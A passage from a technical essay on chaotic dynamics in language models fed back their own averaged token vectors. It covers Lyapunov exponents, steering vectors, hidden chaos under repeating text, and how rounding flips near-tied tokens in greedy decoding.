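The prompt and weights are fixed and the input doesn't grow, so the 896 numbers in x are the full state and trace a path through phase space. The path stays bounded because an average of token vectors always lies within their convex hull. F is smooth, so tiny differences between states have a well-defined growth rate.

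Jones derives that one step multiplies a tiny difference by

(1/T) · C(x) · J(x),

where J is the derivative of the transformer's final hidden state and C is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's own probabilities. If two tokens at a distance D from each other have probabilities p and 1 − p, the variance along the line between them is p(1 − p)D². This is 0.25D² for an even split and only 0.01D² for 99% against 1%. Differences therefore grow mainly where several tokens compete. At very high temperatures, the factor 1/T makes every difference shrink. As T approaches zero, the system becomes greedy decoding with a memory of one token, which has finitely many states and must eventually repeat.

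Jones found chaos at intermediate settings. He varied the temperature and added a steering vector at layer 12, computed as the difference between the average states for philosophical and neutral sentences. Jones measured the largest Lyapunov exponent by starting a second path 10⁻⁶ away from the first, resetting it to that distance after every step, and averaging the logarithm of the factor by which the distance grew. A setting counted as chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the path did not repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer.

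In one region of temperatures and steering strengths, 30% of settings passed this test for chaos when measured for 300 steps after 300 steps of settling. In a random sample of those, 74% stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps. Nearly all of the rest eventually fell into a cycle, some after more than 90,000 steps, so a long wandering phase can look like chaos in a short measurement.

At a temperature of 0.71, 498 of 512 paths approached the same chaotic attractor, and the other 14 reached a cycle of four steps. A plot of the attractor along its two main directions shows layers of thin, folded filaments. Its four largest exponents are 0.274, −1.052, −1.486 and −1.856, so differences between paths grow in one direction and shrink quickly in the next three. A difference of 10⁻⁶ reaches full size in about 50 steps. A standard formula uses these exponents to estimate the attractor's dimension as 1 +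 0.274/1.052 = 1.26. The correlation-dimension method gave no usable estimate because its curve had no straight stretch to fit. This is another reason not to rely on such curves for ordinary text.

Jones doesn't claim that ordinary generation is chaotic. Experiments that feed a model its own output also risk measuring the experiment's construction instead of the model. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes a ring of tokens that a model repeatedly redraws from their neighbours. The ring showed a sharp transition, which Vera Zúñiga measured to three decimal places and later traced to the construction and not to any language model. The recommended check is to vary the model and the construction separately.

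In Jones's experiments, chaos appeared without steering in 11 of 14 conventional models. It also appeared with all 19 prompts, including three that each consisted of a single random vector. Random steering directions made slightly more settings chaotic than the philosophy direction did. Chaos thus seems to be a common feature of feeding back an average, while the model and prompt determine where it occurs and which words appear.

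### A chaotic path under a repeating text

This kind of chaos can be completely invisible in the text. Jones recorded the most probable token at each step, which is what a reader would see. With a steering vector for hostility and a temperature of 1.55, these tokens formed a nonsense cycle, including "I", "Yes" and "heels", that repeated exactly every seven steps for 2,000 steps. Yet the largest exponent was 0.091 per step, so a small difference almost doubles with each repetition.

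The states fall into seven groups, one for each place in the cycle, and the path visits the groups in a fixed order. Within a group, the same token is always the most probable, but its probability changes from one repetition to the next. At the last place in the cycle, that token is a double line break, and its probability varies between 0.235 and 0.254 without settling into a pattern. When Jones plotted each value against the next, the points fell on a curve with a single hump, like that of the logistic map. The exponent of the fitted curve was 0.647 per repetition, within 2% of the 0.636 measured in the full system.

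The same pattern appeared at other settings. Along one line of temperatures, 182 of 1,400 settings were chaotic, and in 65 of these the most probable tokens repeated exactly. A monitor that checked only the words would classify all 65 as loops. Ordinary generation can't behave this way because the model feeds back the token itself, so the same line break gives the next step the same input vector whether its probability was 0.235 or 0.254.

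### How a token hides and then magnifies a difference

Choosing a token works like rounding. If two slightly different last-layer states select the same token, the difference between them goes no further. If they select different tokens, the next inputs differ by the full distance between two token vectors, however small the original difference. When Vera Zúñiga introduced a wrong token during ordinary generation in three Pythia models, the resulting difference persisted in all 96 trials, because generation never revises a token already in the context.

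A small difference therefore matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models greedily in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats that round differently. Across six models and three sets of problems, 49% to 100% of the prompts gave different texts. With TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 school mathematics problems, 59 texts diverged. At the relevant step, the median gap between the two highest scores was about 0.00001 in those texts and 5.9 in the texts that agreed. Rounding error had built up in the layers about equally in both groups, so whether a token changed depended on the gap rather than the size of the error.

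Exponential growth and near-ties predict different times before two paths separate. If differences grow exponentially at a rate λ, making the initial difference ten times smaller delays the separation by a fixed 2.3/λ tokens, or 23 tokens for λ = 0.1. If the paths separate only at a near-tie, a difference ten times smaller needs a tie about ten times closer, so the separation should take about ten times as long.

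Jones's continuous system follows the exponential rule. Jones ran the same settings twice, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations, which alters the rounding. The two runs separated for 190 of 192 chaotic paths, at about the step predicted from their exponents, and stayed together for 182 of 192 periodic paths.

Ordinary greedy texts seem to diverge when rounding error flips a near-tie between the top two tokens, more than through exponential growth of the error. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics across different computing configurations. Over 90% of the texts diverged in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds about 65,000 times more finely. If errors grew exponentially at λ = 0.1 per token, the finer rounding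 would have delayed divergence by only about 110 tokens, which is short compared with a typical reasoning chain, so most of the texts would still have diverged. The near-tie explanation is only approximate, because even fewer than 2.2% would have diverged if the chance of a flip were exactly proportional to the rounding error.

The size of the jump in hidden-state distance is also a poor predictor of whether the final result changes. When Du and colleagues generated programs with Qwen2.5-3B, only 26% were identical in the two formats, but in 98% of cases both versions passed their tests or both failed. For 19% of school mathematics problems, however, changing the format changed whether the model's final answer was correct.
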